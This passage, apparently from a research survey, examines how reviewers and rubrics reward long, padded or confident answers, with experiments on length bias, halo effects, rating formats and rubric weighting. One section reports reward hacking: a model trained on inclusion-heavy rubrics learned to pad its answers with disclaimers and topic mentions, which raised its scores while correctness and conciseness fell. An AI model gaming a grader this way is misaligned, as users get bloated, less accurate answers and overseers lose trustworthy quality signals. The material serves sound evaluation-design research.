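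The padded versions averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. When one randomly chosen reviewer scored the padded version of a report and another scored the original, the padded version got the higher score with a probability of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), counting ties as half. A probability of 0.5 would mean that padding had no effect. Among reviewers who had overseen other referees at the conference, the probability was 0.61, so senior reviewers were only slightly less swayed by padding.

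The added text contained no new content, so extra content can't explain this result. The reviewers may have been treating length as a sign of quality, which works for most reports because few referees triple a report's length by copying out the abstract. But this shortcut is least reliable for high-reward answers, which are often padded.

Reviewers don't always prefer padded answers. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reviewers who saw two rewrites of an answer side by side mostly preferred the less verbose one. Goldberg and colleagues' reviewers each saw only one version, so they had no shorter text to show them how much was unnecessary. This could explain the opposite results, although the experiments also differed in their reviewers, texts and amount of padding. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), described in the next section, lawyers judged pairs of answers again after the researchers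 had switched which one was longer.

### Confident and complex wording

Style can mislead reviewers even when length doesn't. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The crowdworkers read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by models of the time. For each answer they marked ten types of error as present or absent:

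- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Scores rose with length until repetition became common.

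In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about tone, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to use only short words. Crowdworkers checked the answers for the seven most common of the ten error types. The researchers labelled 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers with each type of error, excluding refusals.

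| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex and technical | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

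The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers whatever the tone, and the gap was widest for the authoritative answers. They found more errors in the cautious answers than in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, judging by their pay of £0.60 a pair and median earnings of over £13 an hour.

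Authoritative and complex answers also seemed less repetitive than they were, which matters more directly for a rubric about padding. This finding is weaker than the one about facts. The researchers labelled about 60 answers for each instruction, so 10.5% is about six repetitive answers and the ordinary rate of 5.1% is about three. They also say their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and they could notice an answer's tone while labelling it. The result is a good reason to have reviewers mark where a repeat occurs, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many they miss.

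Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) also found that surer wording raised people's confidence in a model's answers, as did longer explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, they had 179 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The model's explanation sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and it was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or just a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

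The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that the correct one got the higher confidence rating was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which Steyvers and colleagues treat as no real difference. Pure guessing would give 0.5. The models included GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4o, both now old, but the result is more about the readers than the models.

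*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect on people answering questions with a model's help. When the model was right, adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with the model from 67.2% to 78.2%. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation were also more likely to agree with the model, and only 17.2% of their answers were correct.

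A smaller experiment found a less regular pattern. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals whether a model's reasoning and conclusion were correct on 15 critical-thinking questions, after planting errors in seven of the answers. Reviewers had an estimated 54% chance of catching an error in a medium-length answer, compared with 25% in a short one and 31% in a long one. But each length group had only a few of the wrong answers, all to different questions, so a single easy question could have produced the higher rate for medium-length answers.

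### The halo effect

A halo effect may explain why the crowdworkers overlooked errors in confident answers. A bad overall impression can likewise make an answer look worse on separate criteria. This is a serious problem for rubrics because reviewers may score every criterion from the same overall impression.

A correlation between criteria can't prove a halo, for much the same reason that a correlation with length can't prove bias. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined how five crowdworkers and three experts scored 1,600 machine-written news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The average correlation between criteria was 0.543 for the crowdworkers and 0.438 for the experts. The higher figure suggests a stronger halo among the crowdworkers, but a poor summariser may well produce summaries that are both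 incoherent and irrelevant, so some correlation would appear even if reviewers judged each criterion perfectly.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether reviewers judge each criterion separately by sometimes showing them an answer that the same model had written to a different request. For example, a correct pancake recipe is irrelevant to a question about repairing a bicycle, but it is still factually accurate and consistent with itself. A reviewer who keeps the criteria apart will mark it down for relevance but not for accuracy or consistency.

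The crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked more problems with relevance and with misrepresentation of the request, and correctly did not mark more problems with repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request and gave the example of an answer that is correct but irrelevant.

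Hosking and colleagues suspect that reviewers form a first impression and then expect errors to match it. Checking for specific errors can also affect the overall score. Reviewers who had checked an answer against a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than reviewers who had not seen the list. A rubric therefore affects what reviewers notice, in addition to recording it.

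Padding also had a halo effect in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers scored the reports on understanding of the paper, coverage of the required aspects, support for claims and constructiveness. Padding raised all four scores, coverage most, even though the padded reports covered nothing new. A rubric for informative answers is particularly at risk, because a coverage criterion such as "covers what the reader needs" is a natural way to reward content.

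An explanation that seems helpful can also make an answer seem correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to conclude that its answer was correct. They most often called an explanation helpful when the system had generated it after the model answered, independently of how the model had reached that answer.

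### Differences between reviewers

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Each model chose one to five emojis per sentence. The average number of emojis a model used explained 78.7% of the variance between the models' average ratings. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared pairs of models only on sentences where both had used the same number of emojis, the sixth-place model moved to first.

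Only two of the three reviewers rewarded length. With each extra emoji, ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.329 points for one reviewer and 0.085 for another. The third reviewer's ratings fell by 0.024 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Going from one emoji to five would add about 1.3 points to the first reviewer's rating. Three people rating emojis can't show how common either pattern is among reviewers of long answers, but because these three differed, a rubric test should report length effects for each reviewer separately.

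Expertise helps reviewers judge accuracy more than it helps them resist length. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared experts and crowdworkers using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. Crowdworkers' judgments of accuracy gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955, so the correct answer would be expected to win about 51% of the time. The experts were good at spotting the errors, though not perfect. When judging helpfulness, however, they preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did. Experts may get more out of the extra detail, or they may just associate detail with competence.

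Some reviewers hardly respond to length, but that doesn't make them good judges of quality. In the data that Narayanan examined, the crowdworkers' scores had correlations of between −0.006 and 0.087 with summary length, and of at most 0.072 with the experts' scores. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so they weren't scoring at random, but they were measuring something almost unrelated to what the experts were measuring. Narayanan's analysis doesn't establish which group was right.

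Reviewers also differ in how much of an answer they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what 300 online reviewers read by blurring the text and having them reveal it with the mouse. Reviewers skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they later rejected. De Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide before they finish reading. If so, reviewers are likely to miss a closing summary that repeats the opening, and may miss useful content that comes late.

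Pairs of reviewers who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than pairs who agreed (315), perhaps because difficult comparisons cause both hesitation and disagreement. Friedman and colleagues couldn't separate length from reading time, since their longer answers took longer to read. It is therefore unclear whether giving reviewers more time would help them detect padding.

### Criteria that reviewers can and can't keep apart

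The experiments differ too much to combine into one score for each criterion, but they suggest which criteria reviewers judge independently of an answer's other qualities.

| Criterion | How well it stays separate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and formatting | Well | Irrelevance didn't affect either one (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Repetition | Partly | Irrelevance didn't affect it, but confident or complex wording may hide it (Hosking and colleagues) |
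| Grammar and spelling | Well from length | Correlation with length of 0.09 in a study of primary school writing (Fleckenstein and colleagues) |
| Self-contradiction | Poorly | Irrelevance made reviewers report more of it (Hosking and colleagues) |
| Factual accuracy | Poorly | Irrelevance, tone and length all affected it (Hosking and colleagues; Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Coverage | Poorly | Padding raised it (Goldberg and colleagues) |

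The criteria that stay separate are mostly those a reviewer can settle by looking at the page. Refusals and missing lists, for example, are easy to spot. Checking a fact means consulting another source, and finding a contradiction means comparing sentences that may be far apart. Reviewers who skip that work rely mostly on their general impression. Repetition falls in between, because reviewers can easily spot a repeated phrase but may miss a point repeated in new words.

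In the same study of primary school writing, length influenced scores for content, with a correlation of 0.62, but not scores for grammar. But grammar can itself influence scores for content. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite an experiment in which trainee teachers let spelling, grammar and punctuation errors affect their scores after being told to grade content alone. Asking reviewers to ignore a feature is therefore not enough to stop it from affecting their scores.

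How well reviewers apply a criterion can also depend on the quality of the text. In *Where Student Teachers Struggle* (Kim, 2026), 161 student teachers scored a weak, a middling and a strong essay on four criteria. Their accuracy depended on the combination of criterion and essay, and was highest when they scored the strong essay for focus. Reviewers may therefore apply a criterion better or worse to high-reward answers than to ordinary ones, so a trial of the rubric needs to include both.

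## Scales, yes-or-no questions, marked passages and paired comparisons

A reviewer can give an answer one overall score, score each attribute separately, answer yes-or-no questions about it, mark passages in it, or compare it with another answer. Each form records only part of the reviewer's opinion. The table shows how one reviewer might judge answer B, the long, padded answer from the bread example.

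| Form | Judgment of answer B | What the judgment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 2 out of 5 | Whether the reviewer disliked the padding or missed the content that B leaves out |
| A scale for each attribute | Conciseness 1, coverage 2 | Which words are padding, and how strict this reviewer is |
| Yes-or-no items | "Could a reader do without a fifth of the words?" Yes | Whether padding makes up a fifth of the answer or most of it |
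| Marked passages | Five of seven sentences, 55 of 89 words | What B leaves out |
| Paired comparison | Worse than answer A | Why, and whether either answer is good |

### Overall scores and scales

Giving an overall score takes little more time than reading the answer, but the score doesn't show what the reviewer was reacting to. B might get 2 out of 5 for padding, and the short answer C might get 2 for missing content. A developer who saw only the scores wouldn't know whether to cut text or add it. Tone can affect the score too. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded to a separate group of reviewers, and at 0.53 with how complex its language was. The researchers couldn't tell whether assertive answers were better or good answers just sounded more assertive.

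The number also depends on how strict the reviewer is. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveys research on grading written law exams. In one German study, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points, and the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. In another study, the spread was 5.25 points among examiners without a point scheme and 2.94 among those with one.

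Separate scales for conciseness and coverage would show that B is padded and C leaves things out. But each scale gives reviewers another decision to make, and some reviewers will still score more strictly than others. Padding can also raise the coverage score, as it did for the referee reports in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment.

Length needs a different scale from most attributes because an answer can be too short or too long. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) treats length as a choice between categories. In its test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, a model judge put 81% of the answers in the right category. It recognised 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. Human reviewers may do better, but a trial with them should still count missed brief answers and missed wordy answers separately.

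### Yes-or-no items

Reviewers tend to agree more on yes-or-no items than on finer scales. Nagl points out that part of this gain comes from discarding information. If the item is "Could a reader do without a fifth of the words?", an answer that is 25% padding gets the same mark as B, which is mostly padding. A second item with a threshold of one half would separate them, but reviewers would have to make another decision.

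Separate items can show which fault is most common, which an overall score cannot. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations that consists entirely of yes-or-no judgments. Conciseness is one of six basic requirements, along with grammar, word choice, cohesion, coherence and appropriateness. Model-written explanations that failed usually did so because they weren't concise, and only rarely because of word choice or cohesion.

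The result depends partly on the rule that an explanation counts as bad if it fails any one of the six requirements, so an unnecessary sentence is enough to fail it, just as incoherence is. The ratings also come mainly from a single language model, which applied the rubric alone to 4,140 of the 5,060 explanations and together with two people to the other 920.

### Marked passages

Marking shows exactly which words a reviewer considers padding, so someone else can check the judgment and measure the amount of padding. In B, a reader could do without the greeting, the remark that storage matters, the first of two sentences about room temperature, the summary and the sign-off, which make up 55 of the 89 words. The remaining 34 words give the same advice as the earlier 16-word version, so about half of them are wordy phrasing, which a reviewer who strikes out only whole sentences will miss. Reviewers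 also can't mark missing content, so they need a separate question about coverage.

Reviewers may agree on where the faults are even when they disagree about the answer as a whole, as Shaib and colleagues found among their copy-editors. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one copy-editor marked overlapped with passages another marked, depending on the pair. These figures count overlaps even when the two chose different faults, and they include the overlap expected by chance, which can be large when people mark a lot of text.

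The work is slow. In the pilot, articles averaging 871 words took 10 to 15 minutes each, and passages averaging 55 words took 4 to 7. That is one to two minutes per 100 words for the articles and 7 to 13 for the passages, so short answers don't save as much time as their length suggests. The copy-editors were paid $35 to $45 an hour, so each article cost roughly $6 to $11. A form that covered only padding would probably take less time, because these copy-editors also looked for several other faults.

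Reviewers can be inconsistent when they mark one text at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in machine translations of news. When two translations of the same sentence contained the same error, translators who saw the translations separately marked it consistently in only 26.8% of cases for Chinese to English and 45.1% for English to German. When they saw the two side by side, the figures rose to 67.5% and 78.7%. A reviewer of chatbot answers might similarly strike out a closing summary in one answer and overlook a nearly identical one in the next.

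### Paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, a strict reviewer and a lenient one can make the same choice even if they would score the answers differently. Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking the errors in them, but they found that it captures subtle differences in quality less well.

The best comparison of pairs with scales comes from a study of Chinese paintings, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Five experts for each of three types of painting rated 50 works from 1 to 5 on five attributes, such as composition, and also compared the same works two at a time. Rankings built from the comparisons averaged 0.795 for agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, while rankings built from the ratings averaged 0.697. The experts made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings,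 but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when the number of judgments was equal.

Paired comparisons don't show whether any answer is good in absolute terms, because each comparison has a winner even if every answer in the batch is padded. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings from paired comparisons, then placed that ranking on the 1–5 scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Reviewers of model answers could do the same with a few reference answers of known quality.

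Seeing two answers together can also change what reviewers think of them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores from 1 to 7 that reviewers gave to answers individually with scores they gave to two answers at once. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent orders in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties may explain some of this, since two answers scored separately can easily get the same number. The paper suggests that reviewers focus on different qualities when they see a pair. Determining which order is right would require answers whose order is known in advance.

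### Lawyers using pairs and rubrics on the same tasks

*JudgmentBench* uses model answers with an intended order of quality. It takes 30 tasks from a collection built by the legal AI company Harvey, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share purchase. Each task has an expert-written rubric of 2 to 26 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels, following a prompt that set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". It wrote 50 versions for each task and level so that the results wouldn't depend on a single text.

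The reviewers were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task.

| | Paired comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
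| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The researchers calculated the rank correlation by pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task, ranking the three levels and comparing that ranking with the intended one. A perfect match gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5. The table shows the average over the 30 tasks. The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which a lawyer chose the higher-level answer or that answer had the higher rubric score. Equal rubric scores count as half a win, and guessing would give 50%.

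The correlation of 0.908 and the less impressive win rate of 66.9% describe the same judgments. On each task, lawyers made about 17 choices between any two levels. If each choice has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, independently of the others, the majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time. The actual figure was 91%. Paired comparisons therefore worked well when pooled, but a single lawyer's choice went against the intended order about a third of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, and they put two levels in the intended order only 57% of the time. Adding reviewers can't fix this if the rubric gives different levels much the same score.

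The rubrics seem to have rewarded the presence of content more than its quality. On single criteria, excellent and intermediate answers had the same number of points in 75.4% of cases. The excellent answer had more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. For example, a criterion that gives a point for identifying a filing deadline treats a bare mention the same as a careful explanation of what happens if the client misses it. In a sample of five of the rubrics, most of the criteria concerned completeness, so reviewers were largely checking whether content was there. Penalties weren't the main problem, since removing them only raised the share of tasks in which the rubric scores put excellent above intermediate from 57% to 63%.

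Nagl has two objections to this experiment. First, the prompts changed all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. Second, nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers. *JudgmentBench* partly tested the first objection with answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Paired comparisons still had the higher win rate, 58% against 45%, but the judge was the model GPT-5.4, so the results might have been different with lawyers.

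The difference in time per judgment can also mislead, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. The table below shows the median time per judgment multiplied by the number of judgments needed.

| Answers to one question | All pairs | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 pairs, 5.8 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| 6 | 15 pairs, 28.8 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| 10 | 45 pairs, 86.4 minutes | 47.3 minutes |

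Reviewers don't have to compare every pair, so a larger set need not take this much time. But the lawyers may also have saved time by taking shortcuts, and *JudgmentBench* suggests they may have favoured the longer answer.

### When the weaker answer is longer

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one, so a program that always chose the longer answer would have far exceeded the lawyers' win rate of 66.9%. The lawyers clearly weren't just choosing by length. But recovering the intended order doesn't prove that a method measures quality, because a word count does so almost perfectly.

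The most senior lawyers followed the intended order least often. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer in 55.7% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or valued something that the prompts didn't vary. There were only seven of them, so a few individuals could also account for the difference.

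To separate length from quality, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker answer with the same quality setting and a longer target length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new target was 1,400 words, which reverses the 400-word difference.

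| Pair | Judgments | Excellent answer preferred, original pair | Excellent answer preferred, weaker answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Total | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 41.1. The lawyers chose the supposedly weaker answer more than half the time when the lengths were reversed.

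### How much of the preference goes with length

The researchers split the preference for excellent answers into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. In percentage points, their model is

original pair: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

weaker answer longer: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0. In the original pairs, the excellent answers were preferred 20.3 points more often than chance, and about 66% of that lead is associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were the same length. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

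In this model, being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The model combines two influences by adding and subtracting percentage points, which is only one way to combine them. The same calculation on the Bradley–Terry reward scale attributes 65% of the preference to length, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

A more doubtful assumption is that the new version of the weaker answer differs from the old one only in length. A model with 1,400 words to fill may add useful analysis, which would improve the answer, or filler, which would make it worse. Suppose the change in content alone lowers the preference for the excellent answer by c points. The second equation becomes 50 + Q − c − L = 43.7, which gives L = 13.3 − c/2 and Q = 7.0 + c/2.

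| Content of the new version | c | Length part L | Remainder Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | −6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Equally good | 0 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Better | 10 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Much better | 20 | 3.3 | 17.0 |

The two parts are equal when c is 6.3, so a fairly small improvement in content would make length the lesser influence. Estimating c would take a separate check, such as counting the useful points in both versions. Even L isn't necessarily bias, since a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions. The experiment shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on which answer was longer, but not how often length misled them.

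The lawyers didn't score the lengthened answers with the rubrics, so it is unclear whether the added length would have affected rubric scores less. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers did not score higher when model judges graded each answer against a rubric. People may be easier to sway than model judges, as the experiment with padded referee reports suggests.

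### Comparing answers with a rubric

Paired comparisons and rubrics both have weaknesses when reviewers judge high-reward answers. A reviewer comparing two answers may choose the padded one because it is longer. With a rubric, the reviewer may give both the same points because both contain the required content. The reviewer can explain these scores clearly, but they miss the difference in quality. It may help to have reviewers compare two answers while working through written criteria.

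*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs chosen to be difficult. In many of them, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. For each question, experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. Two people then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the better answer 92.0% of the time with the expert-written rubrics but only 61.0% with rubrics written by the model Gemini. This shows that a good rubric beats a poor one, but since neither person judged the pairs without a rubric, it doesn't show whether a good rubric beats having none.

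In the same study, seven model judges did work without a rubric, and they chose the better answer in 38.8% to 57.3% of pairs. With the expert-written rubrics, they did so in 73.4% to 85.3%. Gains this large are unlikely on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had selected pairs that tend to mislead judges. *RubricBench* also had experts write the rubrics, and the models' own rubrics helped much less. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model scored sets of search results, and its verdicts matched human choices in 79.3% of 2,000 pairs with a rubric and 68.7% without one.

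Combining a rubric with paired comparisons doesn't always work much better than using either one alone. Nagl describes a study of four US law school exams in which GPT-5's grades closely matched the professors' when it scored answers against the professor's rubric. Comparing answers in pairs with the same rubric did not improve the match.

Answers can also still tie on a rubric. In one *RubricBench* example, two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the model judge chose between them using a standard that wasn't in the rubric. In another case, the judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Human reviewers could do the same, so the instructions need to state which criteria an answer must meet and how to decide when two answers meet them all.

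In the closest test with people, Song and colleagues had translators mark the errors in two translations side by side. The translators agreed with each other more than when they marked one translation at a time or only chose the better one. But translators can check every sentence against the original text, which reviewers of a chatbot's advice usually can't do.

On a similar form for padding, the reviewer would strike out the words the reader doesn't need in each answer, list the useful points that only one answer contains, and then choose. For answers A and B about bread, the record would show 55 struck words in B, six useful points only in A, and a preference for A. This takes longer than a plain choice, and Nagl notes that nobody has tested comparisons that use reference answers and require a reason for each criterion. In the length inversion, a record like this would have shown whether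 the lawyers chose the longer answers for their added analysis or despite added filler.

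## Writing criteria that do not reward padding

Most criteria in the lawyers' rubrics were inclusion criteria, which give credit when an answer contains a particular piece of content. Penalty criteria take credit away for something undesirable, such as an error or padding. A rubric made up mostly of inclusion criteria favours longer answers even if it never mentions length, because an extra sentence may meet another criterion and rarely undoes one the answer has already met.

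### How the points add up

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a scoring formula that covers both kinds of criteria:

score = (weight of inclusion criteria met + weight of penalty criteria avoided) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a rubric has nine inclusion criteria, each weighted 1, and one penalty criterion for padding. A concise answer meets five of the inclusion criteria and avoids the penalty, while a padded answer meets seven and incurs the penalty.

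| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria met | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Padding penalty avoided | Yes | No |
| Score if the penalty has a weight of 1 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Score if the penalty has a weight of 3 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

If the padding penalty has a weight of 1, the padded answer wins because it gains two points for content and loses only one for padding. A weight of 2 produces a tie, and any higher weight puts the concise answer ahead. HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides the result by the total weight of the inclusion criteria alone. With a penalty of 3, the concise answer would score 0.56 and the padded answer 0.44 under this method.

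Once an answer has triggered a yes-or-no penalty, further padding doesn't lower its score, and each extra sentence could meet another criterion. Even with a penalty weight of 3, a bloated answer that meets all nine inclusion criteria scores 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the concise answer. A second penalty with a higher threshold, like the second yes-or-no item suggested earlier, would reduce this problem.

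No weight is right for every question. The padded answer may deserve to win if its two extra points are things the reader needs, but not if they are a stock disclaimer and a passing mention of a side topic.

### Penalising detail the reader needs

Suppose a third answer also meets seven criteria but contains no padding. With a penalty weight of 3, it should score 10/12, or 0.83. A reviewer who assumes it is padded because it is long will give it 0.58, which is less than the concise answer gets, even though the concise answer covers two fewer points.

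A heavier penalty makes this mistake more serious. Suppose reviewers wrongly apply a penalty of weight p to the detailed answer with probability f, and never wrongly apply it to the concise one. On average, the detailed answer scores higher only if f is below 2/p, where 2 is the number of extra criteria it meets. That limit is 67% for a weight of 3, 40% for a weight of 5 and 20% for a weight of 10. A team that wants a heavy penalty therefore needs reviewers who can identify padding reliably. Requiring reviewers to mark the padded words before applying the penalty should help, because they will find nothing to mark in a long answer without padding.

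### A model trained on lists of things to include

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how answers change when training raises their scores on rubrics like these. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions, each with a rubric from the RubricHub collection. GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers during training. Its grades matched those of a panel of three stronger models on 92.1% of criteria, so outright grading mistakes were fairly rare.

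A classifier model sorted 12,956 criteria for 500 of the questions by what the grader had to check. Criteria about what to include carried 90.2% of the weight: 49.4% for specific statements, 17.9% for lists of items, 11.3% for style, 8.4% for safety disclaimers and 3.3% for mentioning a topic. Criteria about what to avoid, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", carried 8.6%.

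During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers went from earning 27.6% of the weight on criteria about what to include to earning 42.5%, while their share on criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Credit rose most for content that takes little thought to add. It rose by 34.9 percentage points for safety disclaimers and 23.4 for topic mentions, compared with 12.5 for specific statements.

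The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with those of the base model (the same model before this training). The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
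|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and conciseness fell by far the most. Training with a less accurate grader roughly doubled the fall in overall quality, so better grading reduces the problem but does not remove it. The most favourable of the four main training runs used science questions and the more accurate grader, and even there the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

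The judges who worked without the rubric had a prompt that listed conciseness among five qualities to rate, mentioned padding under both conciseness and relevance, and included an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. The experiment therefore compares rubrics that contain little about padding with a prompt that mentions it repeatedly. Judges without such a prompt might have preferred the base model less often.

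All the judges were also models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against medical and science experts on whether an answer met a single criterion, but not on which of two answers was better.

The link between inclusion criteria and length is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked 500 questions through eight stages of training and compared each answer with the average for its own question, so that differences in question difficulty wouldn't distort the result. Answers that earned more weight from criteria about what to include tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.525. For criteria about what to avoid, the correlation was −0.005.

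Answers that earned more inclusion weight also made more false claims (correlation 0.204), apparently because they made more claims overall. Inclusion weight had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.008). Showing that the rubric's balance caused any of this would require retraining the model with different weights, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step.

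The trained model also wrote longer answers to HealthBench questions, but they grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and their overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 76.1% of their weight on inclusion. But the model never trained on those rubrics or saw them while answering, so they can't have limited how much its answers grew. The different questions are a more likely cause.

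Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers to health questions averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on human-written rubrics and 364 after training with the paper's own method. The paper still recommends checking the answers for repetition and templates, because a short answer can also exploit a rubric.

### Length as a stand-in for coverage

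Length and score can correlate even when graders don't give credit for length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams, and model judges graded the answers. On a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge.

The correlation between length and score disappeared when the paper compared writers across all the questions. One model's answers averaged about 230 characters and the other's about 520, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. The highest average, 0.934, came from the model with the short answers. The paper concludes that length is a proxy for coverage. On any one question, the answer that covers more of the rubric tends to be longer, but writers who use more words overall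 don't score higher.

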